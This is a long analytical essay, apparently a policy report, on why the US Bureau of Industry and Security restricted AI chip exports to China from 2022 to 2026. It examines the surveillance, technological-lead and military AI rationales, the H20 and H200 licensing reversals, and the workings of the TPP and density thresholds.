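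To keep selling to China under the rule, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that Nvidia also reduced the H800's double-precision speed but not the A800's. For a year, the limits therefore allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip that was as fast as the A100 in double precision. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security blocked both chips, including the H800, which Nvidia had already made much less useful for simulation. The bureau wrote that it was revising the limits "to ensure ICs [integrated circuits] for AI training are controlled".

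The supercomputer definition works quite differently, since it counts only 64-bit and 32-bit speed. Using the A100's best double-precision figure, the number of chips needed to reach 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) is:

100,000 ÷ 19.5 = about 5,130 chips

A cluster of 4,000 A100s would reach only 78 petaflops, so it would not count as a supercomputer, although each of its chips needed a license. BIS most likely designed the chip limit mainly to restrict AI training and the supercomputer definition mainly to restrict simulation.

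The calculation cannot show how much each danger mattered to the officials who wrote the rule. A weapons laboratory that cannot buy A100s also loses their double-precision speed, and some physics programs run partly at lower precision. BIS gave no figure in the 2022 preamble for how much computing a warhead simulation needs. If a few hundred chips are enough, a laboratory could stay far below the supercomputer definition and buy them in small lots, as Chinese military units have tried to do.

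## Surveillance and human rights

Surveillance is the one reason in the October 2022 preamble that mainly concerns harm to people inside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced AI tools to "monitor, track, and surveil citizens" without regard for basic human rights. Such tools need chips that can process huge amounts of data efficiently. BIS made this argument in one sentence, after a longer passage on military and weapons uses, and did not name any tool, city or police force.

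Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS also said that chipmaking machines can produce chips for applications that enable human rights abuses, and that it would consider human rights when judging license applications.

### The licensing clause and the law behind it

BIS explained in the preamble that it would refuse most applications because buyers might use the items against US national security or foreign policy interests, including "promoting the observance of human rights throughout the world." The binding text, section 742.6(b)(10) of the regulations as BIS printed it in 2022, sets the presumption of denial without giving these or any other reasons.

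The clause made no difference to most applicants, because BIS presumed denial whatever the buyer planned to do. It could have mattered for chip factories with American or allied owners, because BIS reviewed their applications case by case and needed a reason to refuse one. But the factors BIS listed for those reviews were the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans. An official could have objected to a police customer but was not required to check for one.

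The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allows export controls that serve US foreign policy, and it treats the protection of human rights as part of that policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore restrict a chip even if the only people at risk are Chinese citizens. In a passage of the act that BIS quoted in December 2024, Congress said the government should restrict items "if necessary to further significantly" US foreign policy. By that standard, withholding a chip should do a good deal to protect people, and the chip's usefulness for surveillance is not enough on its own. In the October 2022 preamble, BIS did not estimate how much withholding chips would protect people.

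### The Xinjiang listings

The best evidence for this reason is the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 reply to comments on its 2022 rule. One commenter had supported the rule because it would make advanced AI harder for the Chinese government to attain, and had called the use of supercomputers to monitor citizens inappropriate. The bureau answered that it took Chinese human rights abuses seriously and that China had repeatedly used advanced technologies "against its own people."

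As its example, BIS cited additions to the Entity List from October 2019. It had listed the public security bureau of Xinjiang, in northwest China, along with 18 of the bureau's municipal and county offices and several other organizations. BIS had linked them to a campaign against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities that included mass arbitrary detention and high-tech surveillance.

These listings are good evidence that the US government's concern was real and predated the chip rules. BIS acted on it three years before October 2022, during the first Trump administration, when it had no general control on AI chips to justify. The listings are much weaker evidence that this concern involved chips. BIS's description of the campaign does not mention computing hardware, and the A100, which the 2022 limits seem designed to catch, did not go on sale until 2020.

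The 2022 rule's list of 28 Chinese organizations is more closely connected to surveillance. BIS gave no specific explanation for 12 of them, including the image recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Intellifusion, the camera maker Dahua, and the speech recognition company iFlytek. SenseTime's entry on the Entity List cites the October 2019 notice.

Suppliers already needed a license to send SenseTime anything covered by the export regulations. In 2022 BIS extended the requirement for all 28 organizations to more goods made abroad with US technology, including goods that would go into equipment they had ordered. For SenseTime, BIS kept case-by-case review for some protective and detection equipment and for items needed to detect, identify or treat infectious disease, and presumed denial for everything else. This kind of license requirement depends on the buyer, so it applies to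 chips of any speed.

### From the 2023 rules to November 2026

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated surveillance as a human rights problem. In the background to its October 2023 chip rule, it also described surveillance as a security problem, referring to "high-tech surveillance applications that create national security concerns." BIS did not explain how monitoring people in China endangers the United States. "Surveillance" can also mean spying on foreigners, which would be an ordinary security concern, but the 2022 preamble listed intelligence collection separately.

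BIS cited this reason inconsistently in its replies to commenters. When one warned that China might retaliate against the controls, BIS pointed to the reasons in the 2022 rule but gave only military or weapons uses as examples, although the surveillance passage was on the same pages. In another reply, it said that fast-moving technology could serve sensitive national security activities and also aid human rights violations.

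The companion rule on chipmaking equipment went somewhat further. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarized one of that rule's aims as degrading China's ability to violate human rights. BIS applied the same reasoning to high-bandwidth memory in its December 2024 rule. It wrote that advanced AI models and supercomputers need this memory and can "assist in using mass surveillance to commit human rights abuses," and it quoted ECRA's human rights purpose as legal support. BIS justified the same rule's new controls on chipmaking equipment by China's military and weapons programs and did not use the human rights argument for them.

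The two rules of January 2025 open with more general statements. In its abstract of the AI Diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred to "national security and foreign policy interests," a phrase broad enough to include human rights. In its summary of the foundry rule, the bureau said the purpose was to protect national security and help companies comply.

The January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), does not mention surveillance or human rights. It moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review for China, so officials again needed a reason to refuse an application. Exporters must certify that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses. They must also confirm that no one on the Entity List is part of the deal or will have remote access to the chips.

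A customer that rents out computing power also must not give listed organizations remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. So a Chinese data center could not train a face recognition system on H200s and let SenseTime use it over a network. The certification also excludes any "military end user", which the export regulations define to include the national police, so the exclusion can cover a police force that is not on the Entity List. But no condition covers surveillance as such. An unlisted company developing surveillance software could meet the terms if it had no military role and gave excluded organizations no remote access. BIS and the other reviewing agencies could still refuse the license because of human rights concerns, but they would have to raise the issue themselves.

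The Bureau of Industry and Security begins the November 2026 rule by listing the harms that could follow if Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad: more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft and "weaponized disinformation." The bureau does not mention surveillance of citizens in this list or in its press release.

The license requirement also does little to target surveillance specifically. According to Morrison Foerster, it depends on the total computing power a data center supplies and on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, with an exemption for commercial recommender systems. An unlisted Chinese surveillance company could rent 2,000 A100s abroad and stay below the threshold of 12 million total processing performance (TPP), since the chips' combined TPP is just under 10 million.

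### Do surveillance systems need the restricted chips?

A typical face recognition system finds a face in a video frame, turns it into a list of numbers and compares that list with those stored for known people. Developers train the software once, and the police then run it on every camera. This work is easy to divide among computers, because each can process the video from one street without exchanging results with the others.

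Cheaper chips can do this work. Nvidia sold its T4, a data-center card from 2018, for video analysis among other uses. The company rates the card at 130 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

130 × 8 = a TPP of 1,040

The processing performance of Nvidia's T4 card is less than a quarter of the 2022 limit of 4,800. The card exchanges data at 32 gigabytes per second, far below the limit of 600. BIS lowered the limits for some data-center chips in October 2023, but the T4 remained below them. Nvidia says that one card can decode up to 38 full high-definition video streams, so 100 cards could decode the video from 3,800 cameras, although analyzing it might take more cards.

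The separate control on supercomputers would not cover such a system either. A T4 performs about 8.1 trillion single-precision operations per second, so a police force would need about 24,700 cards to reach the 200 petaflops in BIS's definition of a supercomputer. That many cards could decode video from more than 900,000 cameras.

Police search old footage, combine it with phone and travel records, and train new recognition software, tasks that suit large data centers. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that a computing center in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, had used Intel and Nvidia chips for police surveillance since it opened in 2016. Newer AI models that can search video from a written description need even more computing power, and BIS's 2024 argument about high-bandwidth memory applies well to these models.

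The Urumqi center shows that large-scale surveillance uses data-center chips, but it was running years before any chip reached the 2022 limits. Nvidia's leading data-center chip of 2017, the V100, has a TPP of 2,000. A police force that cannot buy A100s can still use a larger number of weaker chips, though this costs more and uses more electricity. The chip limits are therefore more likely to slow the most ambitious surveillance projects than to stop the kind of monitoring BIS described in 2022.

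BIS probably did not design the whole rule around surveillance. The Commerce Control List already had a crime control category, which exists to promote human rights and covers police equipment such as fingerprint identification systems, but BIS put the chips under regional stability. It wrote special restrictions for items going into Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, but none for items going into surveillance systems. The 2022 license requirement for chips applied only to China, although other governments also conduct domestic surveillance.

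A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the entry for computers containing advanced chips covered specialized appliances. BIS replied in 2023 that it covered only general-purpose computers, and gave DNA sequencing machines as an example of what it would classify elsewhere. That distinction is sensible for a rule about computing power, but a rule about surveillance would have more reason to cover a machine that can help police identify people.

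### A driving reason or a supporting one?

Surveillance was most likely a supporting reason. BIS cited it in the main rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the Xinjiang listings suggest that officials did not invent it to defend the chip controls. But it explains very little about which chips BIS restricted. It best fits the part of the 2022 rule that tightened terms for a few surveillance companies, which BIS could have done without controlling chip sales to the rest of China.

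The January 2026 rule does not cite human rights, which shows that the chip controls could continue without that rationale. The omission is weaker evidence of officials' reasons in 2022, because a different administration wrote the rule. The summary of the October 2023 chip rule is better evidence, since it came from the same administration as the 2022 controls and gave only the military aim.

There is little evidence that BIS meant the human rights argument for allies. In December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced a joint initiative on export controls and human rights, so officials knew that some friendly governments cared about the issue. In the press release of October 7, 2022, Thea Kendler listed the surveillance of citizens before military modernization and said that US technological leadership was about values as well as innovation. That message would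 have suited allied governments, Congress and the American public equally well.

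## Keeping a technological lead

A government that wants to stay ahead of China in computing, as well as keep chips from the Chinese military, has a reason to refuse them even to a Chinese hospital, because they add to China's total computing capacity. But it might also decide to sell chips if the income helped American companies develop the next one sooner. Under President Biden, US officials mostly used the aim of a technological lead to justify withholding chips. Since 2025, under President Trump, they have also used it to justify selling them.

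### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule. The prepared text of his speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), describes the earlier policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Such a policy loosens over time, because whenever American companies release a new generation of chips, an older one falls far enough behind to be sold.

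Sullivan said this no longer suited the strategic environment. He said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic chips, which perform calculations, and in memory chips. He did not give a figure for the lead or say when it would be large enough.

His reason was the "foundational nature" of the technology. Earlier in the speech he had called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" for other technologies and described leadership in each as a national security imperative. He credited advances in computing with scientific discoveries and economic growth as well as military modernization. On this view, a lead is valuable even if nobody can connect a particular chip to a particular weapon.

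Sullivan also cited that year's restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced the country to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be "more than just a preventative tool" and could impose costs on an adversary. This is a more aggressive use of export controls than keeping sensitive items from dangerous buyers.

After the rule came out, Sullivan defended it differently. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered on October 12 about the new National Security Strategy, he called the restrictions "carefully tailored" and said they rested on "straightforward national security concerns", such as weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance. He mentioned his September speech and the goal of preserving technological leadership, but did not give a larger lead as the reason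 for the chip controls. He described the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of critical technologies.

Sullivan narrowed the purpose further in an April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He said the controls would stay focused on "technology that could tilt the military balance" (Sullivan, 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*). He rejected the Chinese government's description of them as a "technology blockade" and noted that US-China trade had reached a record the year before.

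These speeches are partly compatible, because a government can control very few products and still try to get as far ahead as possible in each. But "tilt the military balance" limits the purpose of the controls as well as the number of products, and the September speech contained no such limit. The audience may explain some of the difference, since Sullivan was presenting a whole economic policy at Brookings to listeners who included worried allies. The September speech is probably the better guide to what the White House wanted, because he gave it before there was a rule to defend. Officials had not dropped the idea by October, when Kendler repeated the phrase at BIS's public briefing the day after Sullivan's second speech.

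### Slowing China down and the charge of protectionism

Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, expected the lead to be temporary. In a December 2022 panel discussion whose transcript the U.S. Navy published, he said the new controls would slow China's production of the highest-end chips "for a period of time" and added, "They will figure this out." He called export controls the defense and said the country also needed to play offense through the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production.

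When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the October 2023 rules, she told reporters that the goal had always been to limit China's access to chips that "could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence," according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). She also said the controls protected technologies with clear implications for national security or human rights. By her account, the controls had targeted China's progress in AI since 2022, partly for military reasons.

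That December, at a defense forum in California, Raimondo said the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China", could not let it catch up, and would therefore deny it the most cutting-edge American technology (Breaking Defense, 2023). She then returned to the military argument, comparing AI chips in the wrong hands to deadly weapons. Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, reported that she was also asking for more money to enforce the controls, which gave her a reason to use strong language. But her account of the aim matches what she had told reporters in October.

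When export controls aim to stop a rival country from catching up, its government and some American companies may suspect that they are simply protectionist. One commenter on the 2022 rule wrote that American companies often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, which keeps them competitive. Another thought the controls went against US support for free trade and could provoke retaliation. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in October 2023 that it had imposed the controls to protect national security, not "as protective trade measures".

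A third commenter quoted Sullivan's speech and doubted that the United States could keep a large lead by acting alone, because doing so would alienate allies and restrict US companies' sales. BIS replied that the speech was an example of the administration previewing policy and that the 2022 controls were consistent with that policy. However, it still justified the controls by the dangerous uses of the technology.

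Officials' denial that the controls are protectionist is credible for chipmakers. Trade protection usually shields domestic producers from foreign competition, and these controls reduce American producers' sales. The denial is less convincing for American companies that *use* the chips, because they benefit when Chinese competitors have worse hardware, whether or not any official intended it. Since the controls aim to keep a technological lead, that benefit is hard to separate from their security purpose.

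At the start of its October 2023 rule, BIS cited what the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) says about technological leadership to explain why it had tried to avoid undercutting that leadership by interfering too much with trade. Officials can therefore appeal to the same law to loosen a control or to tighten it.

BIS's replies also contain an early version of the later argument for selling. A commenter said the 2022 rule had significantly boosted China's own suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS conceded that Chinese companies might try to fill gaps in the market. It said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make, and would adjust the controls if that changed. Such controls work only while China depends on foreign suppliers, and they give China a strong reason to end that dependence.

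### Selling chips to stay ahead

The Trump administration kept the aim of keeping a technological lead but changed the method. On May 13, 2025, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the agency was abandoning the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing of advanced chips. The agency said the plan would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Jeffrey Kessler, who now headed BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department also announced steps to strengthen chip controls, including warnings about using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and about letting American chips train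 Chinese AI models. The stated goal of the package was to "maintain global AI dominance."

At that point the administration wanted to sell more chips to friendly countries, but it had just become stricter toward China. Nvidia had made the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with the export controls. The H20 was slow at calculation but had fast memory, which matters when a trained AI model answers questions, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory speed.

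On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in "a supercomputer in China". In its May quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

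Three months later the administration reversed the decision, and officials mostly cited competition as the reason. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would get only America's "fourth best" chip. He said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*).

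A technology stack is the chips and the software that developers use to program them. A Chinese company that has written programs for Nvidia's chips must rewrite and test them before switching to Huawei's, so each year of Nvidia's sales makes switching more expensive. Those sales also deprive Huawei of revenue and of customers who would find faults in its products. If this argument is right, an American export ban protects Huawei from its strongest competitor, just as a Chinese import ban would.

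Lutnick said China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, so the United States had to "keep one step ahead of what they can build", Quartz reported. He was describing a lead in making chips, while Sullivan's policy also covered the chips that China could use. If Nvidia sells China a chip one step better than Huawei's, American companies may keep their lead as manufacturers, but Chinese AI developers will have better hardware than they would have had without the sale. Whether that helps or harms the United States overall depends on how quickly Huawei would otherwise have caught up, which none of these officials estimated.

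The plan also needed the cooperation of the Chinese government, which had its own reasons to avoid dependence. Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting, and China told its technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. The article cites a Financial Times report that the remark had intensified an effort, already several years old, to move away from foreign chips.

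In August, Trump added a financial reason. Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent, and Huang had bargained him down. He described the payment as the price of easing the restrictions, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). He also called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent under another name.

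The payment does not fit any of the reasons BIS had published. Paying the US government did not make the H20 any less dangerous in Chinese hands, and if the chip was harmless, the case for requiring a license was already weak. The arrangement may also be unconstitutional, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said at the end of August that the government had said it expected 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the deal as a model for other companies.

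### The terms of the January 2026 rule

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, a much faster chip than the H20. He said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" and that export controls should evolve with technology.

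In the rule's preamble in the Federal Register, BIS wrote that US security and foreign policy objectives "recognize the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and that the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. Congress listed a narrower purpose in ECRA, "qualitative military superiority". BIS did not explain in the preamble how selling faster chips to China would preserve either kind of superiority, nor did it mention jobs or use Lutnick's argument about dependence.

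The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that meet two technical limits: a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit fills the gap in the TPP measure that the H20 had exposed. Published specifications give these approximate figures:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
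| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit is less than 1 percent above the score of AMD's MI325X, which BIS named as an example, so BIS probably chose the number so that this chip would qualify. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold that BIS set in 2022. To qualify, a chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China just under the limit, as it had done with earlier limits.

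Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the sales will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from making similar or better chips for US users. A company with a long waiting list for its newest product could find this hard to promise. In 2023 BIS had insisted that its controls were not protective trade measures, but these terms do give American buyers an advantage over Chinese ones. The terms fit the aim of keeping a technological lead well, but have little to do with keeping chips from China's military.

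BIS also capped the volume. In the preamble, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The binding text applies the 50 percent to aggregate TPP instead, counted from the product's first commercial delivery in the United States to the date of the application. For a single model the two versions give the same answer, because every unit has the same TPP. If a company had delivered 600,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send China at most:

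600,000 × 0.5 = 300,000 chips

Those 300,000 chips would have about as much processing performance as 950,000 A100s, the chips that the government stopped Nvidia from selling to China in 2022. The cap also applies to each product separately. It does not count the newer chips that American companies buy or the chips that China makes, so it does not directly limit China's total computing capacity relative to the United States.

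BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" in a way that would harm US security. This standard is much lower than Sullivan's, because it could be met even if China had nearly as much computing power as the United States.

The remaining conditions mostly concern the buyer and the route the chips take. Besides the certifications on military use and BIS-listed organizations, the exporter must describe the customer's physical security and how the customer checks its own clients, and must name intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A customer that rents out computing power must promise to get BIS's permission before giving undisclosed users the weights of AI models trained on the chips. An independent laboratory headquartered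 in the United States must run tests there on samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says.

The milder policy covers only exports from the United States. Manufacturers produce most of these chips in Asia, so a chip may have to cross the Pacific twice to reach a Chinese customer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds. Requiring the chips to pass through the United States probably helps the government collect the tariff, although BIS did not mention it in its preamble.

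BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. A company in Shanghai could get case-by-case review for H200s it wanted to use at home, but would probably be refused the same chips for its data center in Malaysia. BIS gave no reason for the difference. Military-civil fusion, its stated reason for distrusting Chinese civilian buyers, would be at least as much of a problem in Shanghai as in Malaysia. BIS expected the change to produce only about 100 more license applications a year.

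### Do the sales contradict the earlier reasons?

In July 2025, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Lutnick to oppose the H20 sales. He reminded Lutnick that he had said at his confirmation hearing that the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us." The chairman wrote that selling the H20 would give China a chip significantly better than any Chinese chipmakers could produce.

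Trump had said the opposite, that China already had an equivalent, and this disagreement matters for the administration's case. If Chinese companies can already buy an equally good chip from Huawei, selling them the H20 adds little danger, but they also have little reason to stay with Nvidia. If the American chip is clearly better, they have a reason to stay, but the sale improves China's capabilities. The administration needed a chip that would win customers from Huawei without doing harm, and it published no evidence that the H20 or the H200 was such a chip.

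The select committee accepted part of the case for dependence. In an August letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed selling China only chips at most marginally better than the best it could make itself in commercially relevant numbers, and limiting its total computing power to 10 percent of America's. The committee argued that this would "extend Chinese dependence" on American hardware while holding back the most advanced Chinese AI. The proposal is close to Lutnick's "one step ahead", but it measures the step from Chinese technology and adds a limit on total computing power. The January rule's performance limit instead matches existing American products, and its cap depends on American sales of each product, not on total computing power.

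The conflict with the April 2025 decision is also hard to explain away. The government had stopped the H20 because it might go into a Chinese supercomputer, and nine months later it opened the way for a chip with faster memory and more than six times the TPP. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 67 trillion double-precision operations per second, so the number needed to reach the 100 petaflops in BIS's definition of a supercomputer is:

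100,000 ÷ 67 = about 1,500 chips

BIS kept its separate control on supercomputers, and an H200 order large enough to train a modern AI model could easily exceed that control's threshold. But BIS also wrote that the new licensing policy prevails when an application falls under more than one policy, so it could apparently approve such an order case by case.

Kessler's reply that controls should change with the technology has some merit, because a fixed limit eventually covers ordinary equipment. By January 2026, Nvidia had already replaced the H200 with a newer generation that includes the B200. But a chip remains just as useful for designing weapons or training military AI after a better one comes out. An older chip is less dangerous only if China can already do the same work with other chips, or if American forces have used their better chips to stay ahead. The second possibility is the old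 sliding-scale approach. Sullivan had rejected a lead of a couple of generations as too small, and the H200 was only one generation behind.

In practice the sales also depended on China. On the day BIS issued the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the H200. If Chinese authorities keep their companies from buying American chips, the sales won't strengthen China much or make it dependent. The administration nevertheless kept the broader aim. When BIS tightened the rules on remote access in November 2026, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

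## Advanced AI models as a military danger

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, which for the most advanced models takes thousands of fast chips and weeks or months. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described AI mainly as something the Chinese military was already using. A year later it called the most advanced models a military danger and redrew its chip limits to make such models harder for China to train. In November 2026 it gave much the same reason for restricting Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

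### From "capabilities" to models

In 2022 BIS wrote mostly about "capabilities". JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes that October's press release, in which BIS said it was restricting items and capabilities that China used "to produce advanced military" systems. "Capabilities" could mean a supercomputer, a small program inside a radar set or a large model in a data center. BIS's examples that year, such as jamming and logistics, don't show which of these it meant. OpenAI released ChatGPT about seven weeks after the first rule came out, so BIS wrote it before most people had used a large general-purpose model.

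The October 2023 chip rule is much more specific. In its introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that advanced AI models trained on the controlled chips could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. Later in the preamble it singled out "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". A foundation model is one trained on such broad data that people can adapt it to many tasks. BIS did not say in that passage which capabilities were of concern, but it did list the military uses it feared:

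- better design and use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons
- faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics
- unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and autopiloting
- a clearer picture of the battlefield, and operations that combine several kinds of forces
- "missile fusion", which it did not explain, and precise guidance for hypersonic weapons
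- cyberattacks

Large general-purpose models fit some of these uses better than others. A model that writes software well can probably help with a cyberattack, and one that summarizes reports can help military staff plan. Target recognition and autopiloting usually depend on smaller, specialized models that can run inside a vehicle or missile. A large model might help engineers develop these smaller models, but BIS did not make that argument or name a weapon that relied on a large model.

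As evidence, BIS cited the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of February 2023 to show that China aimed to surpass the military capability of the United States and its allies. It also quoted the assessment's statement that China was rapidly improving its AI and data analysis, which "could expand beyond domestic use." Both points concern China's ambitions and general progress, and neither is evidence that foundation models were already making Chinese forces more dangerous.

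BIS feared that China, and above all its military, would use advanced AI models. Its concern extended to models trained outside the military. In a reply to a commenter, it said China had been open about the importance of advanced AI to military-civil fusion. On that view, a model that an internet company had trained for another purpose could become a military asset.

An exchange in the 2023 rule hints at a wider fear. A commenter wrote that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and "become a threat to the world at large," and BIS replied only, "BIS agrees." This is weak evidence, because the reply is so short and the commenter had also praised the 2022 rule for addressing military use. The December 2024 rule is better evidence, because in it BIS mentioned weapons development by non-experts. A non-expert could be a terrorist anywhere, but BIS used the point to support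 controls aimed mainly at China.

### Limits designed around training

BIS wrote in 2023 that some chips outside the original limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia's A800 and H800 were the obvious examples, since they could still train large models despite their slower links. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that in setting the 2022 limits, BIS underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips and relied too much on the speed of the links between chips. Manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips that let the buyer adjust it later.

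In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security based the new limits on total processing performance (TPP) and a second measure, performance density. It told one commenter that it was keeping the limit on link speed, but the new limits for advanced chips do not include one. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with non-planar transistors. For the A100:

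4,992 ÷ 826 = about 6.04

BIS required a license for data-center chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800 or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A100 exceeds this density threshold by about 2 percent. The 2023 notification exception covered weaker data-center chips, those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

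The density measure was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The table applies the limits to five data center chips, two real and three hypothetical.

| Chip | TPP | Area (square millimeters) | Density | Sale to China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | License |
| A third of an A100 (invented) | 1,664 | 275 | 6.0 | License |
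| A quarter of an A100 (invented) | 1,248 | 207 | 6.0 | No license under these limits |
| Large, slower chip (invented) | 3,000 | 800 | 3.8 | Notify BIS first |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No license under these limits |

Under a TPP limit of 4,800 alone, a company could have sold three of the one-third-size chips in place of each A100. The density limit prevents this, but a company could still sell four of the quarter-size chips instead. BIS apparently accepted this. Splitting a training run among more chips increases the time and electricity they use to exchange data, so the workaround becomes less attractive as the chips get smaller.

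Nvidia's H20 shows a different weakness in the limits. Its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, so it avoided even the notification requirement. BIS had written the limits to catch chips useful for *training* advanced models, but the H20's fast memory made it good at *running* trained models. A military that wants a model's help with planning needs chips both to train the model and to run it.

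The same concern explains why the rules are stricter for data-center chips, since developers train large models in data centers, while gamers mostly buy chips one at a time. BIS said it exempted weaker consumer chips so that the limits would not cover a growing number of them as they improved. It also asked for suggestions on how to exempt other chips that would not raise concerns about "training large-scale AI systems." Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is higher than the A100's. Companies could still use the notification procedure for the RTX 4090 because it was not a data-center product, while the A100 needed a license.

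That distinction depends on how a company designs and markets a chip, and a determined buyer could fill a data center with gaming cards. BIS recognized the risk in general terms, writing that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use some of the less powerful chips to train large AI systems. It wanted advance notice so that US agencies could assess particular sales.

The aim of limiting AI training explains these numbers better than any other reason BIS gave. It does not explain why a model for designing medicines should face the same chip limits as one for designing missiles. BIS justified this with its military argument about China. On the day the rule was released, CNAS (2023) published a reaction from Paul Scharre, its director of studies, who described the goal as cutting off China's access to leading-edge chip technology without unduly constraining American businesses.

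### Renting the chips

A company in Hangzhou can train a model on rented chips. It can pay a data center in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet and download the finished weights. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed a related problem, citing public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. It extended the license requirement to more countries and asked cloud companies for comments on further rules, including requirements to check their customers.

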